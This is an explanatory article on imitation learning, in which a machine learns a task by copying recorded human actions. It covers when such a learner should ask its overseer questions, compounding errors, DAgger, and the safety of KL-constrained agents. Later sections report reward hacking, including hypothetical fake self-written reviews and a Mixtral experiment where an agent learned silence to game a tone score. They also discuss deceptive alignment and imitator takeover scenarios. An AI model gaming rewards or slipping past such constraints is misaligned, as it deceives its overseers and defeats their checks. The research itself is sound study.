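# When a learning machine should ask: imitation, queries and unknown human preferences

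## How can a machine learn from a person's examples and answers?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns a task from records of a person doing it. Engineers use it when people can show a task more easily than they can describe it. A good driver handles hundreds of small situations in an hour and could not write down the rules for most of them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a university textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), adds that letting a robot learn by trial and error can be costly or unsafe, and that a goal written as a formula may have loopholes that the robot exploits.

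However many examples the developers collect, the program will eventually meet a case unlike any of them. It can then guess, refuse to act, or ask the person what to do.

For example, developers might train a program to book lunch for an office's visitors, using a hundred lunches that the office manager arranged herself. She chose a noodle bar fifty times and a pizzeria fifty times, with no pattern that anyone can find. Then a visitor writes that she is vegan, which none of the earlier visitors was.

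The assistant is an agent, a program that chooses actions. The manager is its overseer, the person whose behaviour or goals the agent learns and who answers its questions; papers also call this person the demonstrator, mentor, advisor, teacher or expert. A situation, *s*, is everything the agent can take into account when it chooses, such as the date, the number of guests and their dietary notes. An action, *a*, is what the agent does next. A demonstration is a record of what the overseer did in a situation, so the training data here are a hundred pairs (*s*, *a*). A policy, π(*a* | *s*), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. On an ordinary day, the manager's policy gives the noodle bar and the pizzeria a probability of one half each. A reward, *R*(*s*, *a*), scores an action in a situation, with higher numbers for results the overseer likes better.

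### Two ways to use the same recordings

Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, turns the recordings directly into a policy. The developers choose a model, usually a neural network, and a measure of how much its predicted actions differ from the recorded ones. They then adjust the model until the difference is small. For ordinary guests, the cloned assistant books each restaurant about half the time, as the manager did. A trained network gives an output for any input, so the assistant also books a restaurant for the vegan guest, even though no recording has shaped that output.

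Inverse reinforcement learning turns the recordings into a reward function, an estimate of what the overseer was trying to achieve, and the agent then looks for actions that score well under it. Gammelli and colleagues compare the two methods on a robot that must cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction and can fail at junctions the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning may instead learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful on any street. In the standard version, the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, *R* = *w* · φ(*s*, *a*), and the algorithm searches for weights *w* under which the expert's behaviour scores at least as well as every alternative. Many sets of weights meet this condition, including all zeros, which give every behaviour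 the same score, so each algorithm needs another rule for choosing among them. The method also takes more computation than cloning, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that it usually requires a model of the environment, or access to the real one, to find the actions the reward favours.

Some authors, including the textbook's, call both methods imitation learning. The narrower sense of the term, learning to act as the overseer would, is more useful for comparing the two.

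### What the agent does not know

Both methods depend on the recordings resembling the situations in which the agent will work. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. It can happen because the company moves to another district or begins to host foreign delegations. The agent can also cause it, since a small steering error puts a car where the expert never drove, which leads to more errors.

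An agent can keep track of what it has yet to learn by holding several hypotheses about the overseer, each with a probability. The probabilities before it sees the data are its prior, and those after are its posterior. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data. Suppose the assistant has two equally likely hypotheses about what the manager does for vegan guests. Either she keeps to her usual places and orders something special, or she books a vegetarian café. The hundred recorded lunches had no vegan guests, so both hypotheses predict them equally well, and each still has a probability of one half. If the assistant then asks the manager and she replies "the café", the probability of the café hypothesis rises to 0.9, allowing for one reply in ten being a slip.

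Gaps of this kind also appear when the overseer was present but not paying attention. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry a knife across a kitchen. The person steers well clear of the hot stove but is less consistent about keeping the blade away from people. A posterior computed from those demonstrations can be misleading about people, and the robot must then use its first questions to correct the error. Merker and colleagues therefore edited the posterior before any questions began. They left it confident about features the person had attended to, made it flat on the neglected ones, and pushed it towards zero on irrelevant objects. In simulation, this recovered 13% more reward than the standard method after five questions, averaged over twenty set-ups. The edit depends on correctly identifying which features the person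 neglected, and the robot started at a disadvantage when it wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected.

Asking helps with only some kinds of uncertainty. When the guests have no special needs, the assistant cannot predict which restaurant the manager would choose, even after seeing a hundred more lunches. This is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the overseer or the world that learning cannot remove. The vegan guest raises epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that an answer can reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but a dictionary settles only the second. They note that the difference may not matter to an agent that has to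 decide at once. It matters when the agent can refuse, wait or look for information. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives a test for the distinction: someone who knew the exact probabilities would have no epistemic uncertainty left, even with several outcomes still possible.

A short calculation shows how an agent could tell the two cases apart. Suppose the assistant starts with no idea how often the manager would send vegan guests to the café, so it treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It predicts the café with probability one half, and the standard deviation of the rate is 0.29. If it starts with the same ignorance about ordinary guests and then sees fifty noodle lunches and fifty pizza lunches, its prediction is also one half, but the standard deviation is 0.05. A popular measure of epistemic uncertainty takes the entropy of the prediction (its unpredictability,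 one bit in both cases) and subtracts the average entropy that would remain if the true rate were known. The result is 0.28 bits for the vegan guests and 0.007 bits for the ordinary ones. An assistant that used only the prediction to decide when to ask would treat the two cases alike and ask the manager about noodles and pizza every day.

The distinction is less clear than the example suggests. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers use the two words for more than two quantities. They show that the entropy measure only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and sometimes does so very poorly. Which uncertainty counts as irreducible also depends on what the agent observes. If the manager prefers noodles on rainy days, an assistant that records the weather can predict a choice that used to look random.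 Asking her what decides her choice might be well worth the interruption, while asking which one she wants today teaches the assistant almost nothing.

Celemin and Kober (2021), in *Uncertainties based queries for Interactive policy learning with evaluations and corrections*, built an agent that asks questions both in unfamiliar situations, which it detects by disagreement among several networks, and where the demonstrations contradict one another. The method did better than the methods it was compared with, especially with error-prone teachers. But it also combined two forms of feedback, so the comparison does not show how much the questions about contradictions contributed.

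### What the agent can ask, and what an answer costs

A query is a request by the agent for the overseer's action, judgement or information. Five kinds recur in the literature.

| Query | In the lunch example | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| What would you do here? | "Where would you take this guest?" | An action or a full demonstration |
| Which of these is better? | "The café, or the noodle bar with a special order?" | A ranking of the options |
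| How good was this? | "How was Tuesday's booking, from 1 to 10?" | A number |
| What do you want? | "Does price matter more than walking distance?" | A statement about goals |
| Will you take over? | "Could you book this one yourself?" | A finished task |

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, formally define most of these and add the correction, in which the overseer improves on something the agent has just done. In their scheme, a rating or comparison applies to particular stretches of behaviour, whereas a description gives a value to a set of features and so applies to many situations. Some questions are about plain facts. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of household robots, describes a robot that has learned who owns a cup but not where the cup belongs. When the robot asks, the owner mentions a habit that might otherwise never have come up.

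Demonstrations carry a lot of information but take effort to give. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, call comparisons much easier for people but far less informative. In a study by Merker and colleagues, people who moved a robot arm by hand rated the physical demand at 31.7 on a standard workload questionnaire, against 3.8 for people who only compared pairs of movements. The difference in overall workload, 24.2 against 17.4, was not statistically significant, and the figures come from separate groups of twelve, so the evidence is stronger for a difference in physical effort than in mental effort. In simulations for *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021), examples chosen by the teacher taught most concepts much better than labels on random cases did, and the paper suggests that the whole lesson might therefore be shorter,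 even if each example takes more effort. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) uses demonstrations as a coarse guide to the person's goals and then comparisons to fill in the detail. It proves, under its model of how people demonstrate, that taking the demonstrations first never yields less information than taking the comparisons first.

Comparisons can take a lot of a person's time. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave in a kitchen. The exhaustive set of comparisons had 153 pairs. Participants had finished about 41 when the researchers stopped them at thirty minutes, and at that pace the full set would have taken nearly two hours. A program that picked only informative pairs would have needed fewer. The same people filled in a questionnaire about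 the robot's settings in 4 minutes 10 seconds. Commenting in their own words took 6 minutes 16 seconds, but they found it less demanding, mentally and physically, than the questionnaire.

When people judge written material, much of their time goes into reading. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long chatbot answers, and only 36 seconds more when they also marked specific passages. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a single judgement took just under a minute, while talking through the reasons afterwards took about five times as long. Difficulty also matters. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) cites earlier findings that robots frustrate users by asking hard questions. Some context can help people answer. When Merker and colleagues had the robot name the feature it was unsure about, participants reported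 a lower workload and the robot learned more from their answers, although some participants disliked having to ignore everything else.

Taking over differs from the other answers in who has control. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (2018) sorts teaching methods by this difference. The person has full control when demonstrating, shares it with the machine when intervening, and leaves it to the machine when only evaluating. An overseer who may have to intervene must stay available, which in a moving car means watching the road, while a lunch booking can wait in an inbox.

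### Few questions and few serious mistakes

An agent that asks its overseer questions has to ask few of them and still make few serious mistakes. Either goal is easy to meet alone. An assistant that asks the manager about every lunch makes no mistakes of its own but saves the manager no work, while one that never asks will eventually choose a steakhouse for a vegan.

Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, combine both demands in one formula for a robot that packs objects from a conveyor belt. The robot's score is the reward for its tasks, with penalties for unsafe handling and for ignoring the user's wishes, minus the costs of its questions and its own work. The formula assigns separate costs to the user teaching the robot a skill, stating a preference and doing the task. The robot's planner considers whether a high-cost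 lesson now would lower the total cost because similar objects are coming down the belt. In trials with a physical robot, the planner cut total cost by 23% compared with the best rival method. That reduction depends on the costs the designers assigned to each kind of help.

In *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova instead set a fixed limit on the number of questions their program could ask. The program learned to recognise the parts of a lunch while the food changed form, from a bunch of bananas to a single banana to slices. It asked only when it expected the answer to improve what it had learned, so it still had questions left when the food changed. On that task, it beat every strategy that asked at each turn.

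For a single decision, if an answer would prevent a mistake, asking is worthwhile when the probability of the mistake times the loss it would cause exceeds the loss from asking. Suppose a question takes the manager one minute, and leaving a guest with nothing to eat would lose her an hour. If the chance of that mistake is 50%, the expected loss is thirty minutes, so the assistant should ask. It should not ask her to choose between noodles and pizza, because neither choice would be a mistake.

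This method can fail because the agent has to estimate the probability from the same sparse records that created the problem. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that labelled one picture "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and another "stone wall" with 88%, and was wrong both times. An assistant that is wrongly 99% sure about the vegan guest would calculate an expected loss of 36 seconds, less than the time lost by asking a question, so it would book the table without asking.

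## Where does copying a person without asking fail?

Developers usually measure a clone's error rate by counting how often its action differs from the overseer's on recordings kept out of its training. A low error rate can be misleading for a task with many steps because of distribution shift. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy controls the robot.

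### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a car has to stay in its lane for *T* steps and gets one penalty point for each step outside it. Let ε be the share of steps in the overseer's own drives at which the clone would act differently. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that for a fixed ε, the clone's extra penalty compared with the overseer's can grow with the square of *T*.

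On the overseer's route the clone makes *T*ε mistakes on average, so its chance of making at least one is no more than *T*ε. If it makes none, it drives exactly as the overseer would. If it makes one, it may leave the lane and never get back, which costs at most *T* points. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives the bound, where *J* is the expected total cost of a drive:

*J*(clone) ≤ *J*(overseer) + *T*²ε

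With an error rate of 0.001 and a hundred steps, a program that copies a person can lose up to 10 points more than that person would. A program that labelled a hundred unrelated photographs with the same error rate would make 0.1 mistakes on average, because one wrong label does not affect the next photograph.

The clone's expected loss reaches the full 10 points only if all its mistakes fall at the start. For example, it might take the wrong exit from the car park one time in ten, then follow the wrong road without making another mistake. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the drive and the car never recovers from the first, the expected loss is about 4.9 points, which is roughly half the bound but almost fifty times the figure for the photographs.

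The clone cannot get back into its lane because the overseer never left the lane, so no recording shows how to return. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addressed this problem with an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The overseer first performs the task, and the developers train a policy on the recordings. The learner then performs the task itself, and the overseer labels each situation it gets into with the action he or she would have taken. The developers add these labelled situations to the old recordings, train a new policy on everything, and repeat the process. They keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

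How much this helps depends on how much one wrong action costs if the overseer takes over straight afterwards. Call the largest such cost *u*. Now compare a drive by the learner alone with one in which the overseer takes over for the last step, then with one in which the overseer takes over for the last two, and so on until the overseer drives all the way. Each handover changes the expected cost by at most *u* times the chance that the two would have acted differently at that step. Adding up the *T* changes gives:

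*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(overseer) + *uT*ε

If a wrong turn of the wheel loses one point before the overseer straightens the car, the extra loss is at most 0.1 points instead of 10. If a wrong turn takes the car off a bridge, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is 10 again. The comparison also assumes equal error rates. In DAgger's bound, ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it gets itself into, which are more varied than the overseer's and may be harder to learn.

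Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a floating track that the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and the programs learned to steer from small, coarse images of the screen. Extra laps by the person did not reduce the clone's falls, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after fifteen rounds of one lap each.

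In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the overseer was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against obstacles. DAgger's learner got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those positions, and the learner escaped them in later rounds.

The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where character accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. There, the program's past output affected its next input only through its guess at the previous letter, so mistakes had less chance to spread.

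DAgger requires a person to label every situation the learner visits, which is a lot of work. Later variants need labels for only some of those situations.

### When the recordings are enough

For more than a decade, many researchers assumed that a clone's shortfall relative to the overseer grows with the square of *T*. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the shortfall is often smaller. They studied clones trained with the logarithmic loss, which equals log(1/*p*) when the clone gave probability *p* to the action the overseer took. Developers already use this loss widely, including for language models.

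Suppose that the overseer always does the same thing in the same situation. Up to their first disagreement, the clone and the overseer pass through identical situations, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. The older calculation took the error rate per step and multiplied it by *T* to get this chance. Foster and colleagues bounded the chance for the run as a whole. If the learner chooses among |Π| policies and has *n* complete demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ its shortfall in reward is at most

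8*R* log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

where *R* is the most that a whole run can earn. The number of steps appears only through *R*. If every step can earn a point, *R* equals *T*, and the shortfall grows in proportion to *T* instead of its square. The earlier bound is still correct for a clone with a given error rate. What changed is the estimate of how good a clone the demonstrations can produce.

Foster and colleagues also proved that in this setting no method of asking the overseer can do better than copying without asking in every case. Their counterexample has two situations and two actions, and mistakes are easy to correct. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, clones lost no more reward on long runs than on short ones, once the rewards were scaled to the same range.

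These results assume realizability, meaning that the overseer's policy is among those the learner considers. They also assume that the learner uses one set of parameters for the whole run. If it learns a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows with *T*, and the shortfall can again grow with the square of *T*. An overseer who chooses partly at random, like the office manager with her noodles and pizza, is harder to copy. In the worst case, the shortfall then shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

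The conclusion also depends on what one counts. Foster and colleagues counted whole runs, but an overseer can answer a question about a single moment. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted labelled situations. Their version of DAgger picks one situation from each of the learner's runs and asks only about that one. Its guarantee is better than cloning's if an answer costs well under *R*/μ times as much as one recorded action, where μ is the most that a single mistake can lose. If a run is worth 100 points (*R*) and a mistake loses at most 2 (μ), an answer has to cost much less than fifty recorded actions.

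In four simulated movement tasks, Li and Zhang's method often needed far fewer labels than cloning, and on several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many. The advantage was smaller on the easier tasks. The overseers in these tests were trained neural networks, which can label an isolated moment instantly, whereas a person might first need to work out what was happening.

Copying is also harder for robots. The results for cloning assume that the learner can match the overseer's action exactly most of the time. This is possible when the actions are words or chess moves, but a steering angle can always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors in such continuous actions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If a deviation grows by 10% at each step, it is nearly 14,000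 times as large after a hundred steps.

Surprisingly, the result holds even for stable systems, in which the effects of a disturbance die away on their own. The proof uses two such systems, each with an overseer whose policy keeps that system stable but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in. If it did nothing, it would be stable in both systems but would be a poor copy of the overseer. If it copies the overseer closely, it risks destabilising the system it is in. In a simulation of a system built this way, applying no control gave larger errors than the learned policies at first but ended up better than all of them.

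Simchowitz and colleagues proved the result for imitators whose action changes smoothly with the situation, with at most some uniform noise added. The result need not hold for more complex policies, such as those that use action chunking, a popular technique in which the robot commits to several actions at a time and carries them out without looking again. That advantage may partly explain why action chunking is popular, though engineers usually justify such policies by their ability to represent several ways of doing a task. Sufficiently varied recordings also help. But if the system itself may be unstable, in some cases no method that learns only from recordings avoids exponential growth.

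Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed two of these remedies. Action chunking keeps the learned policy stable if the system is stable when left alone. The other remedy slightly disturbs the overseer's actions during some of the recordings, so that the recordings include corrections. This provides some of the recovery examples that DAgger collects, without requiring the overseer to answer questions about the learner's own mistakes.

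### What an honest imitator cannot rule out

Imperfect copying causes compounding error. An imitator that reasons perfectly from its data has a different weakness, which matters when developers use it to restrain a second agent.

Suppose the developers want the lunch assistant to do better than the manager. They train it by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. Here the reward is the number of stars visitors give afterwards. The assistant may find that it earns the most stars by posting the reviews itself. To guard against this, developers commonly train an imitator of a trusted person first, then limit how far the reward-seeking agent may depart from it. They also do this with language models.

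The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an agent π and an imitator β choosing a single action, it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(*a*) log[π(*a*)/β(*a*)]

where the sum runs over all actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the agent always does something that the imitator would do one time in a hundred, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. If the two have the same probabilities it is zero, and if the agent sometimes does what the imitator never would, it is infinite. An agent with a finite limit therefore cannot do anything that is impossible for the imitator. Its rare acts can become more common, but at a price.

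This protects people only if the imitator rules out what the person would never do. Suppose the manager never writes fake reviews, but the imitator, having seen only a hundred lunches, gives it a 1% probability. The imitator is still excellent by the usual standard, since KL(manager‖imitator) is about 0.01 nats. An agent that matches the imitator exactly, and so writes fake reviews 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the manager.

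Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an ideal Bayesian imitator cannot avoid such leftover probabilities and that a capable agent can exploit them. Their imitator considers every computer program that might be generating the person's behaviour. Each program's prior probability halves with every additional bit of length, so simpler explanations start with higher probabilities. The imitator predicts the next action by averaging the programs' predictions, weighted by the programs' posterior probabilities.

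For any program that predicts the manager well, there is a second program that behaves identically until some event *E* that has never happened, such as the first lunch on a 29 February, and from then on does whatever earns the most stars. If the additions take Δ bits, the second program's prior probability is at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times that of the first. Since *E* has never happened, both programs have predicted every recorded lunch equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

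The same construction works for every program the imitator considers. When 29 February arrives, the imitator must therefore give a probability of roughly 2<sup>−Δ</sup> or more to the manager pursuing stars without restraint, however honest she is. It has no evidence about how she behaves on that date, and "she does whatever earns the most stars" is a short description. A human observer would call the idea absurd because they know things about people that the hundred lunches do not show.

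An agent held near this imitator can wait for the event and then switch. The switch uses up some of its allowance, but only once. After a few star-seeking actions, the imitator's posterior shifts towards the programs that predicted them, and more of the same becomes what it expects. The theorem puts a limit on the total price. For any reward function *U*, any event *E* that happens for the first time now, and any target *v* below the highest achievable value, there is a policy π that exceeds the target and satisfies

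KL(π‖ξ) < [*d* + *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*v*ξ)] / log 2

Here ξ is the imitator, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognises the expression in brackets. The last term applies to the product of the target and the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far. The constant *d* is the length of a fixed code for searching through plans and applying Bayes' rule. In words, an agent can come close to the highest possible reward while departing from the imitator by no more than the length of the programs needed to describe the reward, the new event and the target.

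The divergence in the theorem covers the agent's whole remaining life, so a longer life does not increase it. More training data hardly increases it either. With more data, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows extraordinarily slowly. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to an adult last month with the simplest new thing in the second month of that person's life.

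The theorem does not show that the resulting behaviour is harmful. That conclusion also requires assuming that the reward is imperfect and that coming close to its maximum is bad, as with the fake reviews. The theorem also concerns an imitator that no computer could run, and it proves that a suitable policy exists, not that a real agent would find it.

Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent trained by reinforcement learning and Mixtral continued a conversation between a teacher and a student, with the agent writing the teacher's lines and Mixtral the student's. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, according to how positive a separate program judged its tone. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the researchers limited the agent's divergence from it to a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

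With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and the program scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Conversations ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so silence left room for more replies and a higher total score. The agent also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit more in. It used much of its allowance in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral gave silence a high probability, so continuing it used very little of the allowance. With 10 nats, the agent could not stay silent throughout, but it used most of its allowance trying.

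Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of pairs and above the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. Longer conversations under the same limit did not bring the agent closer to normal teaching. It was silent about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20, although the average divergence per token had fallen. A limit that looks strict per token can therefore allow a complete change of behaviour.

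Ten nats correspond to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps answering a worried student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model of them, as the theory predicts. However, they did not measure the agent's distance from real teachers.

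The experiment does not test one step of the argument, which is that the theorem's policy is simple because "get the most reward" is a short instruction. Silence is simple for other reasons, and it happened to score well. Mixtral is also not an explicitly Bayesian imitator. The study used one reward and seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. The experiment supports the narrower claim that an agent can use a modest allowance to steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show.

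Choosing a different measure of distance does not solve the problem. Under a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences between probabilities, only the acts that maximise the reward become more likely, even when the imitator is perfect. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that asks the person for help when its leading hypotheses disagree.

### When the person and the machine differ

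Unlike in the cases so far, the overseer and the learner often have different information and abilities. In the *Super Mario Bros.* test, the planner could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, while the learner had only features of the recent screen images. The planner's choices can then look random to the learner, however many recordings it has, just as the manager's choice of noodles on rainy days looks random to an assistant that does not record the weather.

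*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) compared several kinds of expert program on a planning problem. Interactive labelling helped most when the expert program had access to the outcomes of future events and the learner did not. It helped less when the expert's runs already covered most of the situations the learner would encounter, and for one of those experts it more than doubled the training time.

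A clone can also fail because it has more information than the overseer needed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes this problem. For example, a clone might learn from recordings of a driver whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the car brakes. The light predicts braking very well, since a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. The clone can therefore learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian on the road. It scores well on the recordings but fails in traffic, because the light stays off until someone brakes. A clone that cannot see the dashboard makes more errors on the recordings but drives better.

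The recordings alone may not show whether the overseer brakes because of the pedestrian or the light, since the two occur together. If the learner drives towards a pedestrian with the light off and asks what to do, the overseer answers "brake", which shows that the light isn't the reason. De Haan and colleagues used such questions, or the results of trial runs, to find out which features influenced the overseer's choices. Without either, the designer needs some other assumption about the hidden causes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) has a chapter on learning from confounded recordings when the learner can neither experiment nor ask.

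A related mistake arises when a model treats its own actions as evidence. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) analyses this mistake in the kind of sequence model that underlies chatbots. Suppose the manager always knows from a phone call whether a guest is vegan, and she books the café for vegans and the noodle bar for everyone else. The assistant does not hear the calls. It copies her overall habits and happens to book the café. When it later orders dessert, it reads its own booking in the log. The manager only ever booked the café for vegans, so the assistant becomes certain that this guest is vegan, although it has learned nothing about the guest. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The remedy is for the model to treat its own past actions as choices that give no information about the guest. It can learn to do this if the overseer corrects the actions it takes. Training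 only on recordings of the overseer teaches it to treat actions as evidence, because her actions do reveal what she knows.

Copying can also fail when the machine lacks the person's abilities. The manager may cancel a reservation because she is confident she can persuade the owner of a full restaurant to find her a better table. An assistant that copies the cancellation but fails to persuade the owner leaves the guests worse off than if it had kept the reservation. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar argument in his essay *Against Mimicry*. He argues that copying a person's behaviour can be harder than achieving what the person wanted, and that a machine that cannot carry out the person's method may do better with a simpler one.

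Theory also suggests that copying can fail when the learner cannot represent the overseer's policy. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), such a learner's disadvantage can grow with the length of the run, and efficient methods are unlikely to do substantially better in the worst case. The paper leaves open whether asking the overseer would help.

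Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) give part of an answer in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* They proved that a learner can match the overseer's results by asking for labels in the situations it reaches itself, as long as it can represent the overseer's value function. This function gives the total reward to expect from each action if the overseer takes over afterwards, and it can be much simpler than the overseer's policy. For example, the manager might choose between noodles and pizza by an elaborate private rule, but if visitors like both equally, the learner can ignore the rule. The number of questions in the guarantee does not depend on how complicated the policy is, though it grows with the fifth power of the number of steps.

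They also proved that recordings alone are not enough for such a learner without further assumptions. A learner that earns the same reward in a different way ends up in situations that the recordings don't cover. In simulated control tasks, their method beat cloning, DAgger and a similar method that did not ask questions, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the overseer's. Interaction can therefore help when a learner is too small to copy the overseer faithfully, a kind of benefit that Foster and colleagues had already called under-explored.

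### Could a pure imitator be an extinction risk?

None of these failures shows that an imitator would be dangerous on a large scale. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would then accept human extinction. A machine that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so anyone who expects the opposite has to explain in detail how it would happen.

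Cohen and Hutter then answer six attempts at such an explanation. David Krueger had suggested that "achieve this goal" is a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would", so an imitator might settle on the first and pursue the goal without human restraint. They reply that an imitator has to explain all its data. People do not plan perfectly, and their behaviour is easy to distinguish from that of something that takes over the world to make sure it achieves its goal. A model that treated people as ordinary in most situations and as perfect planners in a few would be needlessly complicated.

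Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that comes to believe it is writing a story about a superintelligent machine and acts out the story. The reply is that a human author can describe a machine conquering the world but cannot write a plan that would work, so an imitator of that author could not either.

Cohen and Hutter are most cautious about the argument concerning deceptive alignment. In this scenario, a goal-seeking process forms inside the network, behaves well during training so that training leaves it intact, and pursues its own ends afterwards. They answer that the only useful thing such a process could do during training is pass the imitation along, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler. They admit that this answer is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

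A more general objection is that nobody has data on how people behave with total power over everyone else. An imitator with that power would be in a situation very unlike those in its recordings, where its behaviour is hardest to predict. Cohen and Hutter's argument is strongest on the earlier question of how the imitator would gain that power, since it would have to do something no person has managed.

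Cohen and Hutter co-wrote both the theorem about imitators and reward-seeking agents and the later article. In the theorem, a good imitator gives some probability to ruthless behaviour that the person would never show. In the later article, a good imitator is probably safe. These claims are compatible because an imitator that samples its actions from its predictions rarely does what it considers improbable. If it gives an act one chance in a million, it will do it about once in a million opportunities. An agent that searches for reward and has an allowance of 14 nats can do the same act every time, because an act with that probability uses 13.8 nats. A pure imitator doesn't seek out such an act, though the act will eventually occur if enough copies are running.

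Cohen and Hutter conclude that regulators can treat imitators more leniently than agents trained to plan for long-term reward, which they consider a serious extinction risk. Their conclusion does not cover a language model that a company has further trained by reinforcement learning. Developers have a reason to add that training, because a pure imitator is unlikely to do much better than the people it copies.

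## Can an imitator be built to ask whenever it is unsure what the person would do?

A Bayesian imitator that averages its hypotheses about a person gives some probability to acts the person would never commit, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit this. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) instead gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the overseer what to do.

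The guarantees for cloning and DAgger assume a task that restarts after every run, such as a lap of a racing game. The new imitator has to work without restarts. For example, a sales representative who offends a client by email cannot restart the relationship, and no simulation could prepare a program for every client's needs. The imitator therefore has no separate training phase. It begins with no knowledge of the overseer, asks often, and keeps learning from the answers for as long as it runs.

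### How the imitator chooses between acting and asking

Each hypothesis is a policy the overseer might be following, and the policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. The designer gives every hypothesis a prior probability. There may be infinitely many hypotheses, as long as the designer could put them in a numbered list. One example in the paper is the set of all programs that compute a policy in linear time, with higher priors for shorter programs.

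At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the posterior by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the overseer chose. Its own actions are not evidence about her.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps the leading ones. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the cut-off. The imitator keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
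3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives to that action. It takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it asks the overseer and does what she chooses.

As a formula, the probability of a query is

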